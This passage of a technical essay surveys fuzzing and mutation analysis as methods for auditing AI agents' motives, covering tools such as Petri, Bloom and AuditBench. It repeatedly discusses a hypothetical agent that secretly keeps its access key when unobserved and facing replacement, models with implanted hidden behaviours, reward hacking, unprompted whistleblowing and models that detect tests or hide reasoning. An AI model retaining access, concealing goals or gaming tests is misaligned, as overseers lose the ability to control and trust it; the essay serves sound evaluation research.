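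U-Fuzz never uses the verdict on a run to decide what to try next. This helps when the judge is unreliable, because its verdicts can't steer the search toward gaps in the rubric. But after finding a failure, U-Fuzz doesn't direct its search toward similar ones, as RoleFUZZER does.

Meng and colleagues also hid the retrieved memories from U-Fuzz, as they would be hidden from an outside tester of a commercial model. Without them, U-Fuzz kept any input that produced a new kind of response. Meng and colleagues describe this signal as weaker, but U-Fuzz still found more failures than random mutation or an unguided language model did.

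*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests programs in which several AI agents work together. It reads the source code and lists each agent's tasks and the orders in which the agents may act. These lists form the coverage map. The fuzzer then changes which model an agent uses, how random its output is, or the initial order of the agents. On 16 open-source applications, FLARE covered 96.9% of the permitted orders and 91.1% of the individual behaviours, compared with 87.4% and 90.1% for existing tools.

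The paper's summary reports that FLARE found 56 previously unknown failures of kinds specific to multi-agent systems. The existing tools, one of them a version of AFL for Python, found only two to six crashes. In one application that makes short videos, the agent in charge had to announce that the work was finished, but the settings did not let any agent speak twice in a row. After producing the video, it got stuck in a loop. A tool that detects only crashes would miss this failure. The existing tools' coverage of individual behaviours was only one percentage point lower, so FLARE probably found more failures mainly because it had a better oracle.

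Hui and colleagues never mutate the task, because a different task would need a new description of correct behaviour. A search for motives needs a similar restriction. If a mutation adds a line asking the administrator agent to leave its key for the night shift, keeping the key is no longer evidence about the agent's motives. The fuzzer must either avoid changing what the agent is allowed to do or redefine misbehaviour after each change.

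### Searching for a chosen behaviour

A search can also select inputs by how close they bring the model to a particular behaviour, instead of by coverage. Chowdhury and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit research lab Transluce, compiled their WeirdChat catalogue this way. It contains more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. The team chose broad kinds of behaviour in advance, such as giving harmful advice or misrepresenting what the model had done, and looked for single prompts that triggered them.

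Chowdhury and colleagues used two kinds of search. One has access to the model's internals and evolves prompts towards the target behaviour, while the other generates and tests a large number of prompts. They then grouped similar successful prompts and sampled many responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appear in about 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them. Not all are dangerous. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to a question asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, and the researchers don't know why.

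Steering a search by behaviour is difficult when the behaviour is too rare to appear in any sample. If one prompt triggers it once in a billion responses and another once in a million, a thousand responses to each will almost certainly not reveal the difference. An earlier Transluce project dealt with this by using a *propensity bound*. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which presents the lab's work, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce used the bound to guide AI agents, trained by reinforcement learning, in searching for realistic prompts. Among other things, they found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

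A simple bound of this general type shows how one can measure a behaviour without waiting for it to occur. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and let B be the set of responses that show the behaviour. A second model, q, writes only responses in B. Then

log P(B|x) ≥ the average, over responses y written by q, of [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)].

This holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The tester takes responses written by q and computes how likely the tested model is to produce them. A rise in probability from one in a billion to one in a million can then count as progress, even if the model has not yet produced a bad response.

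Someone with access to the administrator agent's weights could do the same with the command that adds a spare key, and track how the command's probability changes from scenario to scenario. Testers of commercial models usually cannot do this, because they lack access to the model's probabilities for text it did not write.

### Petri and Bloom

Two tools from Anthropic generate scenarios automatically but use less feedback than a fuzzer. In Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of the situation to explore. An *auditor* model then invents the setting, plays the users and simulates the tools. It adapts to each reply from the model being tested, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript for deception, power-seeking and other behaviours.

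Petri therefore uses feedback within a conversation but does not by itself carry anything from one conversation to the next. It runs the seed instructions in parallel, and people read the most worrying transcripts and revise the instructions. The first release used 111 seed instructions on 14 models, which Anthropic acknowledged was not enough to explore many possible edge cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more and cautions that the absolute scores are largely arbitrary, since they depend on how many scenarios could bring out the behaviour.

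Sharing results between runs can help considerably. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator identified a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, partly because it fixated on its early guesses. When many investigators worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Researchers can also use Petri to follow up a surprising result with a controlled comparison. In some scenarios, models reported wrongdoing by the fictional company that employed them. Anthropic then varied the scenario and found that reports depended heavily on how much freedom the model had to act and whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report even harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. These models may have been following a familiar kind of story, even though the original transcripts might have suggested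 that they wanted to prevent harm.

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour at a time. The researcher specifies a behaviour, and the system works out how it might appear, writes scenarios, runs them with simulated users and tools, and scores each run from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of runs that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation.

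Bloom writes all its scenarios before running any, so finding misbehavior in one doesn't lead it to write more of the same kind. This makes sense for measurement, because if a search concentrated on situations where the model had already misbehaved, the failure rate would depend on how well the search worked as well as on the model.

When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some reliably brought out the behaviour and others reliably did not. Scenarios with middling average scores varied widely from run to run, and small differences in the conversation could change the result. These unstable scenarios would be good ones for a fuzzer to mutate first when searching for the behaviour. Results also depended on which model played the users. In tests of one artificially planted habit, the altered model and the original scored only about one point apart when GPT-5 played the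 users, but about six points apart when other models did. Anthropic has since integrated Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit.

### Keeping mutated scenarios realistic

A software fuzzer can feed a program garbage because an attacker might do the same, but scenarios for testing an AI agent have to be believable. A failure that occurs only in an absurd situation may have little bearing on ordinary use, and a model may behave differently if something artificial in the scenario lets it detect the test.

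A search that rewards failures tends to make scenarios less believable. Ghate and colleagues point out that optimising every message against the model would produce attacks that real users rarely send, so RoleFUZZER doesn't give its simulated user the scores. The monitor revised 16% of the user messages, and human raters found 87% of the final messages acceptably natural.

Anthropic describes a similar separation in a search over categories of requests. Reinforcement learning rewards the category generator when requests from its categories make the tested model violate its intended character. The model that writes the individual requests is not trained this way, so its requests stay varied and natural.

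These restrictions also limit what we can conclude when a search finds nothing. In Carlsmith's terms, a search restricted to plausible users can support a claim of practical alignment but not full alignment.

Making a test more realistic can also make it less likely to bring out the motive. In Petri 2.0, a classifier identifies implausible actions, and the auditor rewrites them before the tested model sees them. The developers tried to remove only avoidable clues, such as inconsistent tool results, and keep those that the test requires, such as unusual authority. They also moved some opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Several models then took less initiative. After reading the transcripts, the developers concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities. The lower scores were therefore not good evidence of better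 motives. A tester who surrounds the chance to keep a key with routine work should check that the agent noticed the chance.

Real materials avoid some of these problems. Anthropic gave Petri's auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual deployments for tests of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. A model that compared test transcripts with real ones mistook the test for the real one in 32.8% of cases, up from 4.6% without these materials. The figure would be 50% if it could not tell them apart. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which suggests that the cruder tests had measured this behaviour fairly well. This result doesn't show that the cruder tests would also work for a goal the model was trying to conceal.

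### When nothing shows that the search is getting closer

The FUZZ program that compares all four letters at once is a good model of the main difficulty with testing motives. Suppose again that the administrator agent could keep full rights, nobody is watching, another agent is about to replace it, and it has missed its deadline. The agent keeps its key half the time when all four conditions hold, and never otherwise. A scenario with three of the conditions gives the same clean result as a scenario with none, so the search cannot use the agent's behaviour to detect that it is close.

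Coverage feedback still prevents the search from repeating itself. Of the 1,024 combinations in the earlier table of features, four meet all the conditions, one for each role. A tester who works through the table in random order will reach the first of them after about 205 scenarios on average, which is practical. But each additional condition with four possible values multiplies the number of scenarios needed by about four. If the motive depended on eight conditions, the tester would need roughly 52,000 scenarios. The actual number would be higher, because the agent behaves well half the time even in a scenario that meets every condition.

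The search is easier if each condition makes misbehaviour somewhat more likely by itself, as blocking the official procedure did in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment. But even then, detecting the increase can take many runs. Suppose the agent keeps its key in 1% of runs when none of the conditions holds, and each condition doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first doubling, from 1% to 2%, at the usual significance level, the tester needs about 2,300 runs of each version. A software fuzzer usually needs only one run per input, because a program usually takes the same path every time it receives the same input.

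Testers can look for subtler signs of progress than the misbehaviour itself. RoleFUZZER's judge, for example, records partial violations as well as clear breaches. This works when the behaviour comes in degrees, as when a tutor gives away half of a solution, but not for all-or-nothing actions such as adding a key to a server. An agent with a concealed goal also has reason to avoid partial steps that might expose it.

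The model's probabilities are another possible signal, but they can mislead the search. The command that adds a key will become more probable in any scenario that mentions keys often, whatever the agent's motives. A search that maximizes this probability may therefore find scenarios about key management instead of scenarios that tempt the agent. And if the agent gives the command almost no probability until all four conditions hold, the signal will barely change as the search gets closer to meeting them.

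The agent's written reasoning might help more. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 never attacked an outsider, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles. A fuzzer could keep scenarios in which an agent considers the forbidden action, then remove the obstacles the agent mentions, one at a time. An honest agent may also consider the action in order to reject it, so the search would have to distinguish principled objections from practical ones. The search would fail if the model left its real reasons out of its written reasoning.

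Grant Sanderson, who runs 3Blue1Brown, compares Transluce's task to training a model with extremely sparse or nonexistent rewards, and notes that developers of the most advanced models face the same kind of problem. Software testers can sometimes solve it by splitting one comparison into four. The closest equivalent for a motive would be to look for the steps that lead up to the bad action. Before an agent secretly keeps its access, it might check who reads the log or when its replacement arrives, though its task requires neither. A search could reward scenarios where it does. But testers can split a comparison because they can read it in the program, while they have to guess which steps an agent with the motive would take. An agent that already has the information it needs may take none of them.

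## Mutation analysis of programs and trained networks

Coverage measures which parts of a program or scenario space the tests have reached, but not whether they would have caught a fault there. Mutation analysis checks this by planting faults and seeing whether the tests catch them. In the main studies of ordinary software, between half and three quarters of real faults matched a planted one, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match. There is less evidence for neural networks, and the first direct comparison with real faults appeared only in December 2025.

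### Four mutants of a small function

Suppose the company wants to show employees how many days of access they have left, and a programmer writes this:

```
def days_left(day):
    left = 30 - day
    return left if left > 0 else 0
```

The function returns the number of days left, or 0 if the grant has run out. The programmer tests it on day 5, when the answer should be 25, and on day 90, when it should be 0. Both tests pass, and together they reach full statement and decision coverage.

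A *mutation operator* is a rule for making mutants. Common operators replace a constant, swap one comparison for another or delete a statement. A tool applies each operator wherever it fits, usually making one change per mutant. Here are four mutants of the last line:

| Change | Output on day 5 | Output on day 90 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `left > 0` becomes `left != 0` | 25 | −60 | Killed |
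| `else 0` becomes `else 1` | 25 | 1 | Killed |
| `left > 0` becomes `left > 1` | 25 | 0 | Survives |
| `left > 0` becomes `left >= 0` | 25 | 0 | Survives |

The mutant with `left > 1` survives because no test covers day 29, the only day on which it is wrong. It returns 0 then although one day is left, so a test for that day would kill it. The mutant with `left >= 0` takes a different branch from the original only when `left` is 0, and then both return 0. It is an *equivalent mutant*, one that behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it.

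The *mutation score* is the fraction of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill:

mutation score = killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 2 / (4 − 1) = 67%.

Adding a test on day 29 raises it to 100%, although coverage was already complete.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so someone often has to read a surviving mutant to find out whether it is equivalent or the tests have a gap. Large experiments rely on approximations. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) counted a mutant as equivalent if no test in a pool of more than a thousand killed it. This is reasonable with a good pool, but a poor one makes the score too high. If the pool for `days_left` had no test on day 29, the tester would dismiss the mutant with `left > 1` as equivalent and report a perfect score.

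### Two assumptions

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed mutation analysis in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). Gay and Salahirad restate its two assumptions in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023). The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers tend to write programs close to correct, so a few simple changes would repair them. The *coupling effect* is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch more complex ones.

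Without the coupling effect, mutation analysis would take far too much computation. A program with 1,000 possible single changes has 499,500 possible pairs of changes and about 166 million possible triples. If the coupling effect holds, the tester can ignore these combinations.

A programmer who forgot that grants run out might, for example, have ended `days_left` with `return left`, which gives −60 on day 90. A tester who had never thought of this mistake would still catch it, because killing other mutants requires the test on day 90. But if managers can extend a grant and nobody wrote code for extensions, the tests could kill every mutant without checking an extended grant, because no small change to the existing lines adds the missing code.

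### What a perfect score proves

A perfect mutation score proves something weaker than correctness. If a program passes all its tests, and those tests kill every non-equivalent mutant in some set, then either the program is correct or the set contains no correct program.

To see why, suppose the set contains a correct program that behaves differently from the one under test. The tests kill every mutant that behaves differently, so the two programs give different outputs on at least one test. The correct program's output is right, so the program under test fails that test. But it passed every test, so the set can't contain such a correct program. The program under test is therefore correct *relative to* the faults that the tester considered.

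The faulty `expired` function illustrates the argument. Its mutant with ">=" is the correct program. Only a test on day 30 can kill this mutant, and day 30 is also when the original fails.

The same reasoning can rule out infinitely many alternatives with a few tests. Suppose a program computes a polynomial, such as 3x² − x + 4, and the tester knows that both this polynomial and the correct one have degree (highest power of x) at most d. Then d + 1 tests at different values of x are enough to determine whether the program is correct. The difference between the two polynomials also has degree at most d, so it can be zero at no more than d points unless it is zero everywhere. If the program gives the right answer at d + 1 points, the difference must be zero everywhere.

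If a program computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, three tests are enough to show whether it is the right one. Three tests are not enough if the degree might be 3. For example, x² and x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree at 0, 1 and 2, but at 3 they give 9 and 15. If the degree has no known limit, no finite number of tests can show that the program computes the right polynomial.

The tester has to learn the limit on the degree from something other than the tests, such as the program's code. A similar proof about an AI system's motives would need a complete list of possible goals, which coverage also lacks, and a reliable prediction of what each goal would make the system do in the test scenarios. Without them, a motivational search that catches every planted motive cannot rule out one that nobody planted.

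### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Mutation analysis is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch the mistakes programmers make. Andrews and colleagues compared mutants with human-made faults in eight C programs. One, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults found during testing and use. The other seven were small programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic.

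For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests. On Space, the suites caught an average of 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. On the other programs, they caught between 90% and 99% of the mutants, but their detection rate for hand-planted faults averaged 22 percentage points lower. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants resemble real faults, while hand-planted faults are harder to detect. Hand-planted faults would therefore make a test suite look worse than it is.

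This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only one program had real faults, and the people who prepared the hand-planted ones had already discarded about 38% of them because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. Removing so many easily caught faults was bound to make the rest look difficult. The experiment is still a good warning that a test suite's apparent strength depends on who chose the planted faults and how.

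Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, worked on a much larger scale, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and about 230,000 mutants. When developers fix a fault, they usually add a test that reveals it. Just and colleagues compared the test suite with and without this test, and counted the fault as coupled to any mutants that only the new test killed.

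By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant, but the coupling was often weak. When the added test did not increase statement coverage, it killed only two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed no additional ones.

The other 95 faults show what mutation analysis misses. Just and colleagues judged that better operators could have dealt with 32 of them. One of these was a search for the first dot in a name where the program needed the last. For the remaining 63, about one in six of all the faults, they saw no operator that would help. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to change or replace it. In another of the 63, a program multiplied two numbers to check whether either was zero. This can fail when the product is too large to store. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 65,536 times 65,536 comes out as 0.

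Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, analysed almost 15 million mutants that Google's tools had generated in everyday use since 2014. When a programmer submits a change for review, the system mutates some of the changed lines and shows the programmer up to seven mutants per file that the tests did not kill. The more often this had happened for a file, the more tests programmers wrote for it and the fewer new mutants survived. The projects had chosen to take part, so this was not a randomised experiment, but Petrović and colleagues checked several other explanations and rejected them.

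They studied real faults separately, using 1,502 high-priority bugs and almost 400,000 mutants. For 70% of the bugs, the tests that existed before the fix would have missed at least one mutant that the tests added with the fix would have caught. If the tool had shown the programmer this mutant, the programmer might have written a test that exposed the bug. Coverage could not have helped, because the existing tests already ran the code containing the bug.

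Petrović and colleagues also read 50 of the bugs that were not coupled to any mutant, and could not think of a suitable mutation operator for 23 of them. If the sample is representative, the same is true of about 14% of all the bugs, close to the share that Just and colleagues found. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps check whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right algorithm. This seriously limits mutation testing as a model for testing motives, because an AI agent that competently pursues the wrong goal has more in common with a wrong algorithm than with a mistyped comparison operator.

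Gay and Salahirad used a stricter definition, counting a mutant as *strongly coupled* to a fault only if it made exactly the same tests fail, and for the same reasons. They made 32,002 mutants of the lines developers had changed to fix 144 faults. Only 9.9% of the mutants were strongly coupled, but 74 of the faults (51%) had at least one such mutant. That share ranged from 27% in the Closure compiler to 60% in a mathematics library. The result is compatible with the 73% that Just and colleagues found, because a test can kill a mutant without failing in the same way as it does on the real fault.

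All these percentages may be too high for faults that nobody has found yet. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 apparent bug fixes but could reproduce the fault with an existing test in only 437, and isolate it in 357. Developers had therefore noticed, understood and written a test for every fault in the study. Faults that have escaped all testing may be less like mutants, but no study can measure this directly because it would need a sample of undiscovered faults.

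### A dispute about suite size

A test suite with a higher mutation score does not necessarily catch more real faults than another suite of the same size, even if most faults are coupled to mutants. Papadakis and colleagues (2018) tested this on 231 real faults, mostly by drawing random test suites. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was moderate to strong when the suites varied in size, but negligible to weak among suites of equal size. They concluded that suite size explained most of the correlation.

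Chen and colleagues reject this for the same reasons that they reject the similar conclusion about coverage. They also examined four of the faults more closely. If suite size explained the correlation, holding it fixed should weaken the correlation for every fault. But for a fault that only one test in the pool revealed, the correlation was higher when size was fixed (between 0.57 and 0.70) than when it varied (0.39). For a fault that 42% of the tests revealed, fixing size reduced the correlation from 0.38 to zero, because practically every suite caught the fault. The low average that Papadakis and colleagues found is therefore poor evidence against using mutants.

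### Probabilistic coupling

Just and colleagues classified each fault as coupled or not coupled. Chen and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for degrees, which they call *probabilistic coupling*. For a mutant and a real fault, it is

P(a test detects the real fault | the test kills the mutant).

To estimate it, one takes all the tests that kill the mutant and calculates the fraction of them that also reveal the fault. The example below uses `days_left` and gives the same four values as the example in their paper. The real fault is the version that ends in `return left`, and the pool has four tests:

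| | Day 5 | Day 29 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real fault:** `return left` | | | | detects | |
| Mutant `left != 0` | | | | kills | 1/1 = 1 |
| Mutant `else 1` | | | kills | kills | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Mutant `left > 1` | | kills | | | 0/1 = 0 |
| Mutant `left >= 0` | | | | | 0 (no test kills it) |

Any test that kills the mutant with `left != 0` also catches the real fault, while a randomly chosen test that kills the mutant with `else 1` has a 50% chance of catching it.

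Chen and colleagues summarise a set of mutants by the highest value, which is 1 here. They ignore the lower values because many mutants are unrelated to the fault. For their 231 faults, this maximum was close to the probability that a suite that kills all the mutants also catches the fault, and it takes much less computation.

The measure depends on the pool of tests. Without the test on day 30, the coupling of the mutant with `else 1` would rise from 0.5 to 1, although neither the mutant nor the fault has changed. Testers can also calculate the measure only for a known fault. A tester whose search has found nothing does not know which fault to put in the top row, and has to assume that an undiscovered fault would behave like faults people found in the past.

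### Mutating a neural network

A trained network has no line like `left > 0` for a tester to change. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, proposed three other places to plant faults in networks that sort images into classes:

- **The training data.** Operators duplicate some of the examples, remove some, give them wrong labels, add noise or change their order.
- **The training program.** Operators add or remove a layer, or remove a layer's *activation functions*, the steps that let a network compute more than simple weighted sums.
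- **The trained network.** Operators make random changes to the weights, block a neuron's output, swap two neurons or switch off a layer, among other things.

Mutating the data or the training program requires training a new network for every mutant, while mutating the finished network takes almost no time.

Ma and colleagues scored a set of test images by counting the classes it kills in each mutant. The set kills a class if the original network classifies at least one image of that class correctly and the mutant gets that image wrong. For example, if the set has images of ten digits and a mutant gets wrong only some 3s and 5s that the original got right, the set has killed two of that mutant's ten classes. The score is the total number of killed classes divided by the number of mutants times the number of classes. They counted classes because a single such image is enough to kill a mutant.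 With thousands of images, almost every mutant gets at least one wrong, so nearly any large test set would score close to 100% if they counted killed mutants.

An example in *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters. A test set has four images, showing the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7. One mutant misclassifies the first two images and another misclassifies all four. Both mutants are dead by the usual definition, so the ordinary score is 100%. Counted by class, the score is (2 + 3) / (2 × 10) = 25%, which reflects the lack of images for seven of the ten digits.

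In experiments with three small networks, test sets drawn evenly from all classes scored higher than sets drawn mostly from one class. A sensible measure should show this difference, but the result does not establish that the mutants resemble real faults. Ma and colleagues said they were not trying to imitate human mistakes directly.

### DeepCrime and the statistical kill

A later tool, DeepCrime, bases its mutation operators on studies of faults in real deep learning systems. Its developers proposed 35 operators and built 24 of them (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, *DEEPMETIS*, 2021). *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) puts the number of underlying faults at 793. The operators all act before training begins, changing such things as the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the activation functions and the share of wrongly labelled examples.

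DeepCrime also defines a kill differently, because training is partly random. Two networks trained by the same program on the same data usually end up with different weights and make somewhat different mistakes. Suppose networks trained by the original program score between 97.5% and 98.5% on a test set, and a mutant scores 97.8%. The mutant will misclassify some images that a particular original network gets right, but another original network might misclassify them too.

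DeepCrime therefore trains the original and each mutant 20 times by default, then compares the two groups of accuracies. The test set kills the mutant only if the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and its size is not negligible. This criterion, which Jahangirova and Tonella had proposed earlier, makes a tester less likely to mistake chance variation for a fault.

Many of the operators have an adjustable strength, such as the share of training data they delete. DeepCrime searches for the lowest strength that the tests can detect. It first deletes 99% of the data. If the tests detect the change, it tries 49.5%, and it keeps halving the range until it is close to that lowest strength. It repeats the search with the training data in place of the test set, because a network should be most sensitive to the examples it learned from. In an example from Riccio and colleagues, the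 training data can detect deletions of 10% or more and the test set 25% or more. The test set's score for this operator is (99 − 25) / (99 − 10) = 83%.

Riccio and colleagues built DeepMetis, a tool that uses such mutants to improve a test set. It looks for new inputs that the original networks handle correctly but the mutants do not. On average, this increased a test set's ability to detect mutants by 63%. The researchers also hid one mutant at a time from the tool and checked whether the improved test set could detect it, which it did 82% of the time on average. This is encouraging because the hidden mutant represents a fault that nobody has thought of. But DeepCrime made the hidden mutants too, so they may have resembled the other mutants more than an unforeseen fault would.

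### What is being mutated

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, question whether all of this counts as mutation testing. They compare training to writing tests first and then revising a program until it passes them. The training algorithm corresponds to the programmer, the training data to the tests and the network to the program. On this view, mislabeling training examples changes the tests rather than the program. Only changes to the trained network clearly fit the original idea, and some of those are unrealistic, since no training algorithm duplicates a layer.

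They also argue that neither of the 1978 assumptions applies easily to trained networks. A network has no obvious "close to correct" version. Developers do not want it to fit its training data perfectly, because a network that does so has often learned accidental details. The difference between simple and complex faults is also unclear. Retraining a network without any change can alter it considerably, while noise in a few images may have no effect. Some of the most important faults are not small mistakes. A biased dataset can lead to discriminatory decisions even though no single example in it is wrong.

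The objection about wrong labels matters less if the purpose is to judge a separate set of test images, because altered training data still produce an altered network and the test images stay the same. The doubts about realism are more serious and also apply to motives. Nobody knows what counts as a small change to a system's goals, or whether tests that catch a crude wish for power would also catch a subtle one.

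### Recent comparisons with real faults

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) was the first study to compare network mutants directly with real faults. Real faults are hard to collect. In earlier work that the paper cites, researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the deep learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow.

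Ahmed and colleagues took faults from four public collections. For each fault, they trained several copies of the faulty version, the repaired version and the mutants. They estimated how often each test input exposed the real fault and how often it killed each mutant. They also measured how far the inputs that killed a mutant also exposed the fault, and how much the two sets of inputs overlapped.

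Mutants made before training did significantly better on both measures than mutants made by altering a finished network, and the advantage was consistent across individual operators. This supports DeepCrime's approach. However, DeepCrime makes one change at a time, and *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* points out that a real fault can involve several.

Mutation analysis takes far longer with the more realistic mutants. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared the two kinds on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The analysis took less than 49 minutes with mutants made after training and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime's. Developers are therefore still trying to make better mutants from finished networks. Ahmed and colleagues describe one tool for this, MuFF (2025), which generates mutants about 61 times as fast as DeepCrime and is only slightly less sensitive to the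 quality of the test set. *TensorMutation* (November 2026) presents a method for learning how to mutate a network's weights.

Mutants that are easy to make can be useful even if they are unrealistic, provided that someone calibrates the mutation score. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found a strong relationship between this score and the share of faults that a test set detects, but the shape of the relationship varied widely between networks. A score of 80% might indicate good tests for one network and mediocre tests for another. The researchers therefore used each network's training data to work out what share of faults a given score corresponded to. Their predictions were then off by an average of about nine percentage points. This calibration would be difficult when testing motives, because it requires many known failures of the system under test.

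Most of this research also concerns faults that make a network less accurate, but a bad motive need not reduce accuracy. Suppose a mutant differs from the original on one input in 100,000. A test set of 10,000 inputs would probably contain no such input, and even if it did, average accuracy would hardly change. Under the statistical definition of a kill, the mutant would count as harmless. To detect an agent that secretly keeps its access in rare circumstances, a tester would have to count that behaviour in scenarios that could bring it out, and compare the count with that of an agent known not to have the motive. The results of Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that testers should train the motive into a model, as researchers already do with language models, rather than edit the finished weights.

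## Models with implanted goals as mutants

Researchers can train a goal or a habit into a language model and then check whether a search finds it. Some searches find most behaviours planted in certain ways but few planted in others. Nobody has yet measured whether a search that finds planted goals also finds goals that arise in ordinary training.

### Measuring what a search can detect

Developers often report the result of a safety test as a pass rate, such as good behavior in 97% of scenarios. This figure is weak evidence of safety unless one knows how often the same test would catch an unsafe model. A 2026 proposal would use mutation analysis to estimate this. Testers would train copies of a model to misbehave in known ways, such as flattering users or subtly seeking power, run the usual tests on every copy, and calculate the share of copies the tests catch. This share estimates the tests'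 *sensitivity*, the probability that they detect a fault when one is present.

Testers would also vary the strength of each fault. They might train one copy to flatter users 5% of the time, another 10%, and so on up to 50%, then plot the probability of detection against that rate. The curve would show the weakest fault that the tests can reliably detect. DeepCrime does something similar for image classifiers by searching for the smallest deletion of training data that a test set detects.

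A simple calculation gives an idea of the shape. Suppose a search includes n runs in which the administrator agent could keep its access. The agent keeps it with probability s in each run, and the judge always notices. Then

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − s)^n.

With 40 such runs, the chances are:

| Share of runs in which the agent keeps its access | Chance that the search detects it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% |
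| 1% | 33% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 99% |

A fault can also be weak because it shows in few scenarios. One agent might keep its access in 1% of runs whatever the scenario, while another keeps it in every run of 1% of scenarios and in no others. Running forty different scenarios once each gives a 33% chance of catching either agent. Running four scenarios ten times each still gives a 33% chance of catching the first agent, but only a 4% chance of catching the second. A single curve would not show this difference, so testers should vary the two kinds of weakness separately.

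The proposal also includes a harder check, in which testers would train a copy of the model to pass the tests while misbehaving in scenarios the tests don't cover. If they succeed, passing the tests doesn't show that a model will behave well elsewhere. These checks are expensive to run on the largest models, and unlike a mutated program, a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

### Fifty-six mutants

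*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is the nearest thing to a full mutation experiment on language models. The team trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery or growing steadily more peppy, appear in many conversations. Others need a particular context. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the 14 are closer to habits than to goals, and none is power-seeking or reward-seeking.

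The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, which correspond to two mutation operators. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 transcripts of conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, but included no demonstrations.

Many of the models admitted to their behaviour when asked, which would have made them too easy to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an automated system to provoke confessions and a language model to rewrite the answers without the admission. Half of the models learned only from examples to imitate, including the rewritten answers. The other half also learned from the original confessions, as examples to avoid, and confessed less. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them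 and two ways of training against confession produced 56 mutants.

All 56 models still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. AuditBench was not designed to vary that strength, so it provides a score for each class of mutant but not a detection curve.

### What counts as a kill

An *investigator agent*, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, tries to identify each model's planted behaviour. Its instructions reveal that there is one. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations, and some versions have an additional tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses. A language model compares them with the planted behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each model and set of tools.

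A test kills a mutated program if the program's output differs in any way from the original's, but here the investigator must name the hidden behaviour. A bug during the project shows why the stricter rule makes sense. For the models that learned from confessions, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly taught the model to write a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. These models sometimes finished their answer and then invented the user's next message. A test flagged 66.3% of the worst affected model's responses for this. Anyone could have told that model from the original without learning anything about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

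The rule is lenient in other respects. It doesn't penalise wrong guesses, and every model in the benchmark has an implanted behaviour. An investigator that put flattery on every list of ten guesses would always succeed with the flattering models. Running this investigator on the original Llama as well would show how often it guesses each behaviour when none has been implanted.

The AuditBench score is the share of runs that succeed, whereas an ordinary mutation score is the share of mutants killed. One could instead count a model as killed if any of its 16 runs succeeded, but those runs produce 160 guesses, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have to check them all. The share of runs better estimates what one audit would achieve.

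### Scores by tool and by planting method

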